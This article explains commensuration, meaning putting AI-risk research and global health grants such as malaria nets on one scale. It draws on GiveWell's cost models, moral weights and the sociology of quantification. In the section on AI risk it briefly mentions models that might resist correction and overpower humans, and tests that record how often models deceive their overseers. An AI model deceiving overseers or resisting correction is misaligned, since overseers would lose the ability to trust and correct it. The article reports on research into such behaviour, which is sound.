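# Commensuration: Comparing AI Risk with Global Health and Other Causes on a Common Scale

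## What does it mean to put AI risk and global health on one scale?

Commensuration means converting different kinds of things into amounts of one measure. Some donors and researchers use it to choose between charitable causes. They estimate how many lives a dollar would save if spent on mosquito nets and how many if spent on research to make AI safe, then compare the two figures.

Suppose a donor with $1 million is choosing between two grants. One would buy insecticide-treated bed nets in Uganda, where malaria kills many small children. The other would pay a small team of AI safety researchers, whose work might slightly lower the chance of a disaster that kills everyone. To rank the grants by how much good they do per dollar, someone has to pick a unit, such as lives saved, estimate each grant's effect in that unit, weight it by its probability and divide by the cost.

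*Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates how many deaths a $1 million grant for nets in Uganda would avert. It costs about $22 to get one more child under five sleeping under a net, so the grant reaches about 45,000 children, and each net protects for about two years. Without nets, malaria and associated causes would kill about 0.64% of those children each year. Nets cut that by 51%, so the grant averts roughly 290 deaths. But other funders might have bought the same nets anyway. GiveWell puts the chance of that at 20% to 60%, depending on the country and the campaign, and lowers the Ugandan estimate by 32% to account for it. After this and some other corrections, the grant averts a death for about every $5,000, or about 200 deaths in total.

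The donor can take the same steps with the research grant, but has to guess most of the inputs. The unit is again deaths averted. The grant's effect is a reduction in the chance that AI kills everyone, which depends on how likely the disaster is without the grant, how likely the team is to find something useful, how likely AI companies are to adopt it, and how likely it is to work if they do. About 8 billion people are alive, so to match the nets, the $1 million would have to lower the chance of extinction by one in 40 million. A reduction that small looks easy to achieve, but no experiment could distinguish it from one in 40 billion or from zero.

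### What counts as commensuration

The term "commensuration" comes from sociology. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define it as "the comparison of different entities according to a common metric". They treat it as a means of rationalization, roughly the spread of calculation into decisions people used to make in other ways. They also treat it as "a mode of power", an idea taken up in later fieldwork on rankings. Their definition describes something people do, and it leaves open whether the things compared had a common measure beforehand.

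People can also compare things without a shared unit. The donor might notice that the nets have better evidence behind them and that fewer funders support the research, then decide after some thought. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where money and careers do the most good, has generally wanted a more explicit method. In *Apples and oranges?* (2014), Giving What We Can, a group that asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, described comparing unlike benefits as an important part of effective altruism and split the task into two steps. The first is to list the benefits. If someone in Malawi avoids malaria next year, that means less suffering for them, less stress for their family, a less crowded hospital and perhaps a few thousand dollars of productive work. The second is to weigh the items on the list, for example by observing what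 people pay for such benefits or asking how much they value them.

Giving What We Can also argued that nobody can avoid weighing hard-to-compare goods. It compared refusing to do so with choosing a partner by social security number because a sense of humour and kind eyes are hard to weigh against each other. The analogy is a good argument against choosing arbitrarily but a weaker one for a common scale, since people who choose partners sensibly don't convert humour and eyes into units. Giving What We Can conceded in the same post that its methods mostly measure benefits to identifiable people, so effects on future generations need different or further methods. This gap matters if part of the case for AI safety concerns people who do not exist yet.

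Commensuration requires more than ranking, which puts things in order without measuring the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of a square's side and its diagonal. The ancient Greeks could see that the diagonal was longer, but without irrational numbers they had no common unit for saying exactly how much longer. Funders use rankings too. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* describes a system in which staff sort grants aimed at global catastrophic risks into five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest that the funder is open to supporting. Staff can tell from the tiers which grant to prefer, but they would need a common scale to tell how many tier 3 grants are worth one in tier 1.

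Pricing is commensuration with money as the metric. Cost-benefit analysis is the familiar case. Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, describes how it assigns monetary values to things with no market price, as if they were commodities. Counting lives saved or years of healthy life avoids pricing the benefit at first, but funders may still convert those units into money. Open Philanthropy, for example, valued a year of healthy life at $100,000, so a charity that saves one for $100 earns a 1,000-fold return. The $100,000 figure is not a market price, but it lets staff compare a health grant with one that raises incomes.

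Some people reply that certain things are incommensurable, which can mean two different things. The weaker claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that one option may be better although nobody can say by how much. The stronger claim is that neither option is better and they are not equally good either. The usual argument for the stronger claim relies on small improvements. Suppose the donor thinks neither grant is better than the other, and then a few hundred nets are added to the first. The improved net grant is clearly better than the original one, so if the two original grants were equally good, it must also be better than the research grant. Many people in that position would still not be inclined to switch, which suggests that the grants were never equal.

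Philosophers disagree about what this establishes. Some think the options have a ranking and the chooser lacks the facts to know it. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness in "better", which has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang holds that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. For nets and AI research, missing facts seem the most natural explanation, at least if the donor counts only the deaths of people now alive. Deaths from malaria and from an AI disaster are not hard to express in the same unit, but the donor doesn't know the probability of the disaster.

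### The units

These terms turn up throughout the calculations. The meanings of DALY, existential risk and marginal cost-effectiveness follow Open Philanthropy's glossary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | The size of an outcome multiplied by its probability | A 10% chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives |
| DALY (disability-adjusted life year) | The loss of the equivalent of one year of full health | A person who dies ten healthy years early loses ten DALYs |
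| Existential risk | A risk of human extinction, or of another disaster from which humanity could not recover | A pandemic that kills a billion people is a global catastrophe; one that kills everybody is an existential one |
| Basis point | One hundredth of a percentage point | A fall in risk from 5% to 4.99% is a fall of one basis point |
| Marginal cost-effectiveness | What the next dollar achieves, given what others have already spent | The first $1 million covers the district with the most malaria, and the next $1 million saves fewer lives somewhere less afflicted |

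The comparison relies mainly on expected value, which can be the same for a near-certain small benefit and a very unlikely huge one. Donors need to know the expected value of additional funding, since no donor funds all of global health or all of AI safety.

### Who does the comparing

GiveWell looks for programs that save or improve lives the most per dollar, and directs donors' money to them. It expects its grants in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion. People usually use its calculations as the benchmark for other causes, partly because it publishes them in so much detail.

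Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, funds both of the causes the donor is choosing between. It began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). By the time it changed its name, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), and had been funding AI safety since 2015.

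The two organisations still work together. In August 2026 they announced the largest grant either had ever made, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Coefficient Giving contributed $212 million and GiveWell $64 million (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell expects the money to avert about 67,000 deaths. Coefficient Giving also funds AI safety and sometimes invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. It now plans to give any equity it receives from those companies to the foundation, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*, so some of its AI investments may eventually pay for nets.

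The AI safety work that Coefficient Giving supports falls under alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), control (limiting the harm a system can do even if its aims are wrong) and governance (rules and institutions for the companies and governments involved). People who think AI could kill everyone usually argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than humans, and that nobody yet knows how to reliably give such systems the right aims. They add that a system with the wrong aims might resist correction and be able to overpower us.

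### What the evidence looks like on each side

GiveWell's evidence for nets comes mainly from a meta-analysis of 23 randomized controlled trials, studies in which chance decides who gets the nets. The meta-analysis indicates that distributing nets reduces malaria cases by 45%.

Before the DRC grant, GiveWell also ran its own test. Net campaigns there reach provinces at different times, so nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border can differ mainly in how recently they got nets. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* reports a comparison of such households, using a 2023–2024 national survey that asked women about their children's births and deaths. Recent campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths overall. More than 80% of children under one slept under a net in the months after a campaign, but only about half did two years later,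 which gave an idea of how fast nets wear out. GiveWell responded by funding more frequent campaigns in up to five provinces. It hired an independent researcher to replicate the analysis and was still reviewing the results when it announced the grant.

The figures for bed nets also involve plenty of judgement. Nobody counts malaria deaths directly in most of the places where they happen. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* cites the World Health Organization's estimate of 610,000 deaths in 2024, with a range from 561,000 to 738,000. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) puts malaria's share of young children's deaths in the DRC at around 56%, based on models that use few direct observations. As an outside check, a study of tissue samples from the dead in Sierra Leone found that malaria was a cause of around 43% of deaths. In its 2023 model, GiveWell also assumed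 that each malaria death comes with another 0.75 deaths recorded under other causes, and called this "a highly uncertain best guess". Even its confidence intervals reflect how unsure its staff feel. Still, these judgements adjust quantities that somebody has measured at least roughly, and new surveys can change them.

There is no comparable evidence for how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or for how much safety research reduces that probability. Human extinction has never happened, so there is no frequency to start from, and nobody can run a controlled trial of whether safety research prevents it. Donors have to rely on the judgement of people who study the question, arguments about how very capable systems would behave, and tests of current models. In a typical test, researchers put a model in a situation where it could finish a task by deceiving its overseers, and record how often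 it does. The results can show that a new technique makes deception rarer in the models tested. But using them to estimate the probability of extinction, and then the small part of it that $1 million would remove, takes several steps of argument, and well-informed people can put very different numbers on each step.

Coefficient Giving tries to translate the outcomes of its global health and wellbeing work, such as economic growth, new vaccines and lower lead exposure, into comparable terms. Where the ultimate goal is very hard to measure, as in its example of lowering the probability of catastrophe from bioterrorism, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less informative and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and rankings. A funder with long experience of both kinds of grant therefore doubts how much a formal calculation adds for some of them,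 although this doesn't prove that the conversion is impossible.

### What to ask of the number

In *What's New with Numbers?*, Mennicken and Espeland (2019) review research on quantification. For each area of life they cover, they ask what uncertainty the numbers address, how the numbers affect power, and what the numbers lead people to notice or miss. For a conversion between bed nets and AI research, the questions are what people learn from it, what they miss because of it, and who gains authority from it.

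Coefficient Giving points out that philanthropy has no single metric like profit. It thinks many great opportunities go unfunded as a result, though in many ways it welcomes the variety of approaches. Even a rough common measure, such as lives saved per dollar, could show that a donor is paying a hundred times as much to save a life through one grant as through another.

A common scale hides how likely each option is to succeed, as the donor's example shows. The nets and the AI research have the same expected value, two hundred lives saved. But the nets will very probably save many children, while the research has only a tiny chance of determining whether humanity survives.

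The estimate for bed nets draws on trials, household surveys and mortality records that outsiders can examine and dispute. The AI estimate depends much more on whose probabilities the donor trusts. If the person the donor trusts raises the estimated reduction in risk tenfold, the research grant looks ten times as good, and no survey can check the new figure.

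## What have sociologists found when unlike things are turned into one number?

The estimate that malaria nets avert a death for about $5,000 depends partly on a guess about how many deaths malaria causes indirectly. GiveWell publishes the guess, but people who repeat the estimate usually leave it out, so donors may not see it. Sociologists have studied how numbers leave out information like this since the late 1970s, in insurance companies, government agencies, courts and universities. They have also found that people change their behaviour once somebody puts a number on it, and that some refuse to accept the number at all.

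Espeland and Stevens begin their 1998 article with a liberal arts college that gave its faculty surprisingly large raises. Some professors felt uneasy about how little the college paid its other staff and offered to share the money with them. The administrators declined the offer. Magazines use faculty salaries to rank colleges, so paying other staff more would not have improved the college's ranking.

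Commensuration, in their account, turns differences of kind into differences of amount, as when nets and AI research both become deaths averted. *What Numbers Do*, the foreword to a later book on the subject, adds that once people know a number they find it hard not to think in terms of quantity. (Phone numbers are an exception.)

The conversion works by discarding information. This is most of its appeal, since nobody can keep every fact about two programs in mind at once, but it also makes the result look firmer than the evidence. Espeland and Stevens borrow the idea of "uncertainty absorption" from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. Someone draws a conclusion from messy evidence and passes on only the conclusion, so the people who receive it can't tell how weak the evidence was.

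Sociologists have called commensuration a mode of power because whoever chooses the unit decides which features of the options matter. The choice often looks technical, so people who lose by it may not realise that anyone made a choice. Once the argument is about coefficients, authority also shifts from people who know a river or a village from long experience to analysts who can defend the coefficients.

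The effects of commensuration vary in strength. Espeland and Stevens distinguish cases by how elaborate the technique is, how openly people do it, how deeply institutions have built it in, and who carries it out. A shopper comparing prices uses a scale so familiar that it hardly seems like a conversion. GiveWell's model is elaborate and unusually open, but few institutions outside effective altruism rely on it, so people still see its conversions as GiveWell's own.

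Espeland and Stevens see declaring something incommensurable as another way of valuing it. When a parent won't say how much money a child is worth, the refusal is part of being a parent, not an admission that they don't know the price. The philosopher Joseph Raz called such things constitutive incommensurables. Espeland and Stevens expected people to make these claims where a conversion threatens an identity they care about, or where two ways of valuing meet, such as those of family life and the market. Such a claim can be sincere and important without settling whether a comparison is possible.

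### The Yavapai and the Orme Dam

The best-documented refusal comes from Arizona. For more than 40 years the Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that builds dams in the western United States, planned a dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet. It would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, most of them Yavapai. Espeland's *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994) draws on her year as a social analyst on the bureau's study of the dam, along with fieldwork on the reservation, interviews and archives.

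For the first 30 years, the bureau's documents didn't treat the Yavapai as relevant to the decision. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 changed that by requiring federal agencies to assess the effects of their projects and compare a range of alternatives, including doing nothing. The bureau's first attempt to assess the dam's effects on the Yavapai, in 1976, went badly. The bureau's consultants argued that since the Yavapai had survived earlier forced removals, they would probably survive this one.

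In 1978 the bureau started again and gave the job to planners, sociologists and biologists, newcomers in an agency that engineers had dominated since 1902. They thought an explicit decision model would be more rigorous and give the public more say. They put prices on the economic effects of each plan and scored the public's preferences with a trade-off formula. A "Social Well-Being Account" then reduced all the social effects to a number, which meant putting the removal of the Yavapai on the same scale as flood reduction and the relocation of a few non-Indian residents.

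Many Yavapai found this absurd and immoral. One teenager compared it to selling your mother. The government's tentative offer was $33 million, and some officials took the refusal as a request for more. Dobbin (1999), reviewing Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water*, compares the encounter to "Who's on First", the comedy routine about two people talking past each other. The older engineers kept repeating the dam's benefits, the newer planners assumed that the Yavapai were bargaining, and the Yavapai couldn't understand how federal staff didn't see that the land wasn't a commodity.

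Espeland mainly criticizes the model for what it left out. It compared future states of affairs, so it could not take the past into account. In 1875 the government marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles over the mountains in winter, and many died. When Theodore Roosevelt created the Fort McDowell reservation in 1903, he promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them off their land again. One man asked, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'" The model also could not show that one group would lose the land and another would get the water.

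Some of these gaps were faults of this model. Analysts can give extra weight to losses that fall on people who gain nothing, and they could have counted a broken promise against the dam, since only the dam would break it. Espeland accepts that in theory they could also have valued the land more highly to reflect its history. But readers would have seen only a larger number, without learning the history that the Yavapai thought people most needed to know.

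In September 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai, some of them in their seventies, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in temperatures of up to 110°F. Later that year the Interior Secretary, James Watt, decided against the dam. The new plan was to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one at a different site.

Refusing a price didn't remove the trade-off. Phoenix still wanted water and flood protection, and Watt still had to pick a plan. The formal procedure also helped the Yavapai in some ways. Espeland thinks the bureau would surely have built the dam if the law hadn't forced it to work out alternatives, and the social analysis gave heavy weight to the loss of the land. But the law only required agencies to set the alternatives side by side, and the bureau itself chose to use a common metric. So the case is good evidence for making officials compare their options, but much weaker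 evidence that they need a single scale to do it. We also can't tell from the case why Watt decided as he did, because the march, the study and an acceptable alternative all came at the same time.

The Yavapai objection applies only partly to charity. The Yavapai were refusing to sell something of their own, whereas a donor choosing between bed nets and AI research is deciding which strangers to help. The donor will favour some over others whether or not anyone writes down a number.

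### Law school rankings

Watt made his decision only once, whereas *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year, so researchers can watch schools respond to one ranking and then see how those responses affect the next. For their 2007 article *Rankings and Reactivity*, Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, professors and other law school staff. Reactivity means that people and organisations change what they do because someone is measuring them.

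The sociologists found, among other things, that the rankings were a self-fulfilling prophecy. The magazine gave heavy weight to a survey that asked academics, lawyers and judges to rate schools. Few of them knew much about most of the schools, and last year's ranking was an easy guide. Applicants with high test scores also preferred higher-ranked schools, and their scores then counted towards the next ranking.

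The ranking put law schools with different strengths, such as teaching working adults at night or sending graduates to Wall Street firms, on a single scale, where a tiny difference in score could move a school several places. Schools responded by shifting scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. Some put weaker applicants into part-time programs, whose students' scores the formula left out, and some gave their own unemployed graduates short-term jobs to report them as employed. *Rating the Rankings*, in the sociology magazine Contexts, reports that schools greeted new rankings with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings, although most educators disliked the method.

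Interviews alone can't establish how much of this the rankings caused, because deans have reasons to blame them for unpopular decisions. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster 2006) tested the question statistically with data on law schools from 1996 to 2003. A school's rank had significant effects on where students chose to go and on the school's own admissions decisions, and for some schools these effects changed its later rank. Some of the initial differences in rank were small and statistically random, which makes the causal claim more convincing because a random difference can't reflect a real difference in quality.

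Applicants still had reasons to welcome the rankings. Law school is expensive, and without outside figures they depended heavily on what the schools chose to tell them. Anyone borrowing for tuition would want to know how many graduates find jobs. It's less clear what applicants gain when a magazine combines that figure with test scores and reputation into one score.

A funder that ranked AI safety groups by their estimated reductions in risk could have a similar effect. The groups would have reason to favour whatever work the funder's forecasters found persuasive, and outsiders could not check the results as they can by counting how many of a school's graduates have jobs.

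### Life insurance and oil spills

Deans went on resenting their number, but resistance to life insurance faded. Viviana Zelizer's *Morals and Markets* (1979) examines why life insurance sold so poorly in the United States in the early nineteenth century, when Americans already insured ships and buildings. Zelizer studied insurers' advertising, pamphlets and trade journals, and concluded that many people thought it wrong to put a cash value on a life, and some feared that buying a policy would hasten death. Sales rose sharply from the 1840s, as insurers learned to present buying a policy as the duty of a good husband and father.

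Life insurance became part of dying well, so pricing death did not take away its meaning, though critics of money might have expected it to. The timing fits Zelizer's explanation, but families were also moving to cities, away from relatives who might have supported a widow, and insurers were recruiting more persistent salesmen. The insurers' papers are better evidence of how they sold policies than of why people bought them.

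In later work that Espeland discusses, Zelizer found people undermining money as a common measure while still using it. Women who had no right to control money hid some household cash and set it aside for special purposes, and they no longer saw those dollars as interchangeable with others.

The price put on nature can vary greatly depending on who does the valuing. Fourcade (2008) outlined a comparison of how France and the United States rank wine, index digital material and value nature in money. Her 2011 article *Cents and Sensibility* examines the valuation of nature through lawsuits over oil spills. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, economists working for the state asked a national sample of households what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The typical answer was about $30, which came to $2.8 billion across all US households, mostly from people who would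 never visit the coast. Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for about $1 billion.

In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled about six times as much oil off Brittany as the *Exxon Valdez* later spilled in Alaska. French claimants sued in a Chicago court, and their experts estimated how much marine life the oil had killed and what it was worth. The judge rejected that part of the claim, so the award covered costs such as cleanup and lost business but not the dead wildlife. After the *Erika* sank off the same coast in 1999, a French court eventually recognised ecological damage as a loss, but it awarded small sums for it.

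Fourcade connects the difference to the law, to the standing of economists in American courts and to how people in each country understood nature. Americans treated the Alaskan coast as a wilderness that belonged to the whole nation, while the French saw their coast as a place where particular people lived and worked. The comparison covers only three spills over two decades, under different laws, so it can't separate the effects of these causes.

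The *Amoco Cadiz* case suggests that refusing to price nature may not protect it, because a court has to award a sum and a loss with no accepted price counts as zero. But the American method had problems too. Exxon-funded research found that people offered to pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Such answers may express how much people care about birds, but they are a poor measure of what each bird is worth to them.

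### Why institutions adopt numbers

Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) gives the best-known explanation of why officials want figures that are so easy to dispute. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance". In a small group whose members know and trust each other, an expert's judgement is often enough. Strangers can't rely on it in the same way, but they can check whether the expert followed the rules. Numbers therefore matter most to people who have to satisfy suspicious outsiders, and experts with little standing adopt them more readily than experts with a lot.

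Porter describes how British actuaries, who had the standing of gentlemen, told Parliament in the 1850s that no fixed formula could replace their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less freedom to rely on judgement, because railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. By the mid-twentieth century it was defending them with increasingly standard cost-benefit rules. Espeland applies Porter's argument to the Bureau of Reclamation, where the newer staff turned to a formal model after the 1976 assessment damaged the bureau's credibility.

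Porter's account explains why people adopt numbers, but not whether the numbers are good. It fits GiveWell, which asks people to trust its claims about children thousands of miles away and publishes a model that commits its staff to steps a stranger can check. An estimate of how much a research grant lowers the risk from AI can look just as impersonal, even though it depends mostly on whose probabilities it uses.

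The historian William Deringer, whose work Mennicken and Espeland review, gives a different account of eighteenth-century Britain, where calculation flourished after the revolution of 1688. He attributes this more to its usefulness in political argument than to the state's wish for control or a general lack of trust. After the South Sea Bubble, a speculative mania in shares that burst in 1720, rival camps used competing calculations to argue over the size of the national debt, and numbers gained authority through these disputes. This account is more hopeful for anyone who publishes a cost-effectiveness model, since the model gives opponents something specific to dispute.

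### Numbers in the hands of outsiders

Groups with little power have often used numbers in this way. Mennicken and Espeland give the example of Alfred Kinsey's 1948 survey, which reported that 10% of white American men had been more or less exclusively homosexual for at least three years. The figure helped the gay rights movement present homosexuals as a minority large enough to organise politically. Protesters against inequality used the figure of the richest 1% to rally people. Latino activists urged people to take part in the US census, hoping for more political and economic power. In each case the group needed a number that its opponents would also recognise.

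But most outsiders lack the training, skill and access to check somebody else's calculation. Morten Jerven, whom Mennicken and Espeland also cite, found that African development statistics are often arbitrary and full of errors, yet still play a key role in deciding where scarce resources go.

Nobody has turned these findings into a general theory. Lamont (2012), in *Toward a Comparative Sociology of Valuation and Evaluation*, tried to bring North American and European research together so that theory would accumulate. Mennicken and Espeland (2019) advised against a unifying account and thought it premature to call the study of quantification a subfield of sociology, because so much depends on the setting. They did say that quantifying something always intervenes in it, but that working out how much takes detailed knowledge of the case. They also think people tend to leave out whatever is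 hard to measure.

Commensuration probably looks more troublesome in these studies than it is, because sociologists tend to study conversions that people fought over. They are unlikely to do a year of fieldwork on a useful measure that nobody resents. The cases establish that putting unlike things on one scale can provoke resistance, move money and change what organisations do, but not how often it has these effects.

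Some newer studies look at people who convert only part of what they compare into a common measure. *The incommensurables* (2019) examined how a regulatory indicator was made. The regulators preferred a common measure but let some categories stay outside it because this had benefits for regulation, most of them previously unrecognised.

Nuclear safety is a closer parallel to AI risk, since experts in both fields have to reason about disasters with few or no precedents. *Production of Limited Commensurability in Crises* (2026) draws on documents, interviews and observation of experts at work in France after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The experts related certain features of the accident to various existing scales and metrics, rather than putting the whole accident on one scale.

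## How do charity evaluators combine lives, health and income in one unit?

GiveWell puts nearly everything its grants achieve on one scale. *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes* (GiveWell, 2025) gives very rough estimates that $10,000 could correct clubfoot, which causes pain and makes walking difficult, in about eight children, or prevent about two children from dying of malaria. A donor could also give the money to people living in extreme poverty. To compare such options, GiveWell assigns each outcome a moral weight, which is a number of units, and divides the total by the cost.

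One unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption (the goods and services they use) for a year. GiveWell (2025) values preventing the death of a child aged one to four at 127 units, and sparing a child a lifetime of disability from clubfoot at 30. The donor's $10,000 would therefore produce about 254 units through the malaria program and 240 through the clubfoot program. When totals are this close, GiveWell relies heavily on other considerations, such as each organisation's track record.

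### The cash benchmark

GiveWell then compares each program with handing out cash. It assumes the recipient consumes $2.15 worth of goods and services a day, which was close to the World Bank's poverty line when GiveWell set the benchmark. GiveWell estimates that a dollar given to such a recipient produces about 0.003 units, so a unit costs a little over $300. The $2.15 is adjusted for low local prices and is much less in ordinary dollars, so doubling it for a year costs less than $785. Giving away $10,000 in cash would produce about 30 units. The malaria and clubfoot programs each do roughly eight times as much good with the same money, which GiveWell writes as 8x.

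GiveWell's bar is the lowest score it will fund. GiveWell sets the bar where it expects to have enough money for every grant it finds above that score, so the bar falls when it expects larger donations. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell lowered the bar from 8x to 6x. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) estimates that this may allow about $90 million of grants this year that GiveWell might not otherwise have made.

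Until November 2025 the benchmark was a real program in which the charity GiveDirectly gives cash to poor households. GiveWell had assumed that neighbours who received nothing ended up slightly worse off. It then reviewed a study which estimated that the transfers' effect on the local economy was 2.5 times their size, with most of the gains going to people outside the program. According to GiveDirectly, GiveWell raised its estimate of the program's cost-effectiveness to three to four times the previous figure, and this study accounts for almost half of the increase.

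If GiveWell had kept GiveDirectly's program as its benchmark, every other grant's score would have dropped to a third or a quarter of its old value, even though the nets and medicines were no less effective. GiveWell chose a new definition partly because it kept the benchmark close to 0.003 units per dollar and old scores comparable. GiveDirectly's program now scores 3x to 4x, which is still below GiveWell's funding bar.

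### Where the moral weights come from

GiveWell has tried several ways of choosing the weights. In 2008 it preferred to leave the major judgements to donors. By 2017 it was asking its staff for their values and using the median, according to GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* (2019). Some staff considered life expectancy or a family's grief, and others considered how a child develops as a person. In early 2019 staff valued a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. The weights shifted as people joined and left the organisation.

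Later that year GiveWell paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. The respondents put more weight on preventing deaths, relative to raising incomes, than GiveWell's staff had. They also valued young children's lives well above adults', whereas the staff had done the opposite. GiveWell combined these answers with its earlier work and settled on the same value, 100 units, for a young child's life and an adult's.

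GiveWell needed values for deaths at particular ages, so in 2020 it asked about 70 of its largest donors to compare them. The resulting weights start at 84 for a newborn, peak at 134 for children aged five to nine, and fall to 86 at forty and 12 after eighty. A newborn who dies loses more years of life than a five-year-old but gets a lower weight, so the weights don't depend only on years lost. GiveWell acknowledges that these donors knew little about recipients' lives and were not a diverse group.

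For illness, GiveWell starts with published disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for death. It gives clubfoot in both feet a weight of 0.237, so treatment that helps for 50 years adds the equivalent of nearly 12 years of healthy life. GiveWell values each of those years at 2.3 units, which makes the treatment worth about 27 units. To get the 2.3, it took the value it places on preventing a death at each age from ten upwards, divided it by the years a person of that age has left, and averaged the results.

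Since early 2019, the value of a young child's life in these units has risen from 48 to 127. Preventing such a death with nets therefore counts for more than twice as much against cash as it did then, although nets prevent no more deaths. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* credits the recipients' answers with moving GiveWell's money towards health charities, especially those that save young children.

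However, many of the people surveyed rejected the exchange. IDinsight repeated the questions in Kenya in 2025, with more checks that people understood them and more time to think. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that roughly a quarter said no number of extra cash recipients would persuade them to choose cash over saving one more child, about the same share as in 2019. When the alternative to cash was access to family planning for a young woman, nearly everyone refused to switch.

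These answers resemble the Yavapai's refusal to name a price for their land, but these respondents did rank the options, always putting the child first. They rejected the idea that enough cash could make up for a death. That implies an infinite value, which an analyst can't average with finite ones. The median still works if fewer than half of respondents refuse, but it is the same whether those who refused meant "a great deal" or "never". Someone who sees only the figure of 127 can't tell that a quarter of respondents wouldn't make the trade at all.

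Philosophical assumptions can also change the number severalfold. *Estimating moral weights*, by the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on wellbeing, compares two views of why death is bad. If death is bad because of the good years it takes away, the paper values preventing a young child's death at 154 doublings of consumption. The value falls to 33 on the view that also considers how strongly someone is connected to their own future, because that connection is weak in very young children.

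GiveWell isn't satisfied with its weights, which it says grew out of ad hoc projects and lack a clear rationale. It notes that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, some programs that raise incomes might meet its funding threshold, and it would probably fund fewer programs that save lives. It also offers donors an online tool to try their own weights.

### Adjusting for weak evidence

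GiveWell uses the weights to value preventing a death, but it also has to estimate how many deaths a program prevents. It lowers a trial's result if it doubts the evidence or expects the program to work less well than in the trial. It also discounts benefits that arrive years later, partly because circumstances might change before then.

These adjustments matter more when a funder is looking for the best program. If ten programs are equally good and their estimates differ only by chance, the funder will choose the one with the highest estimate and then be disappointed. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* discusses Noah Haber's argument that GiveWell was exposed to the curse because it didn't model its uncertainty explicitly. GiveWell tries to deal with the problem by adjusting the individual inputs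 it finds doubtful. It says it doesn't know whether the adjustments are right, because it rarely learns the true values it would need to check them.

GiveWell's staff also look for mistakes in their own models. After one review, they changed their assumptions about how long nets last and how quickly the insecticide wears off, which moved the estimates by 5% and 11%. They also began treating long-term income more consistently. Children who avoid illness may earn more as adults, and these gains now make up 20% to 30% of the top charities' benefits, compared with 10% to 40% before, according to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*. All these changes are small compared with the effect of revising the moral weights.

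### The cost of saving a life

GiveWell's best-known figures are costs per life saved and don't use the units. The current figures, in *Our Top Charities*, are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024.

| Program | Charity | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | Helen Keller Intl | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | Malaria Consortium | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
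| Cash incentives for vaccination | New Incentives | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Malaria nets | Against Malaria Foundation | $6 per net | $5,500 |

A net costs $6, but saving a life with nets costs $5,500, because most children who sleep under a net would have survived without one. GiveWell rounds the cost of saving a life up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't think its models are precise enough to show smaller differences.

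The averages also hide large differences between places. GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) describes two grants for malaria medicine. In Borno, Nigeria, treatment cost $6 per child and about $3,500 per life saved. In Togo, it cost $12 per child and about $6,500 per life saved. The $276 million grant for nets in the DRC works out at about $4,100 per death averted.

A new donor may achieve less per dollar than these averages suggest, because GiveWell fills the best funding gaps first. At a bar of 6x, a program whose only benefit was preventing deaths among children aged one to four would qualify at roughly $7,000 per death prevented. The averages also cover only a minority of the money GiveWell has recently directed. According to GiveWell, about $303 million, or 71% of the total in its 2025 accounting year, went to programs outside the four top charities.

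The cost per life leaves out the nets' other benefits, such as higher incomes later in life. In 2021 Open Philanthropy calculated that a charity scoring 8x saved a young child's life for about $6,000 to $7,000 if the other benefits were ignored. When they were included, the cost of doing as much good as saving a young child's life was about $4,000 to $4,500.

### Coefficient Giving's unit

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, defines its unit, 1x, as the good done by giving $1 to a much richer person, someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone. Under this assumption, a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone who earns $500 a year as to someone who earns $50,000.

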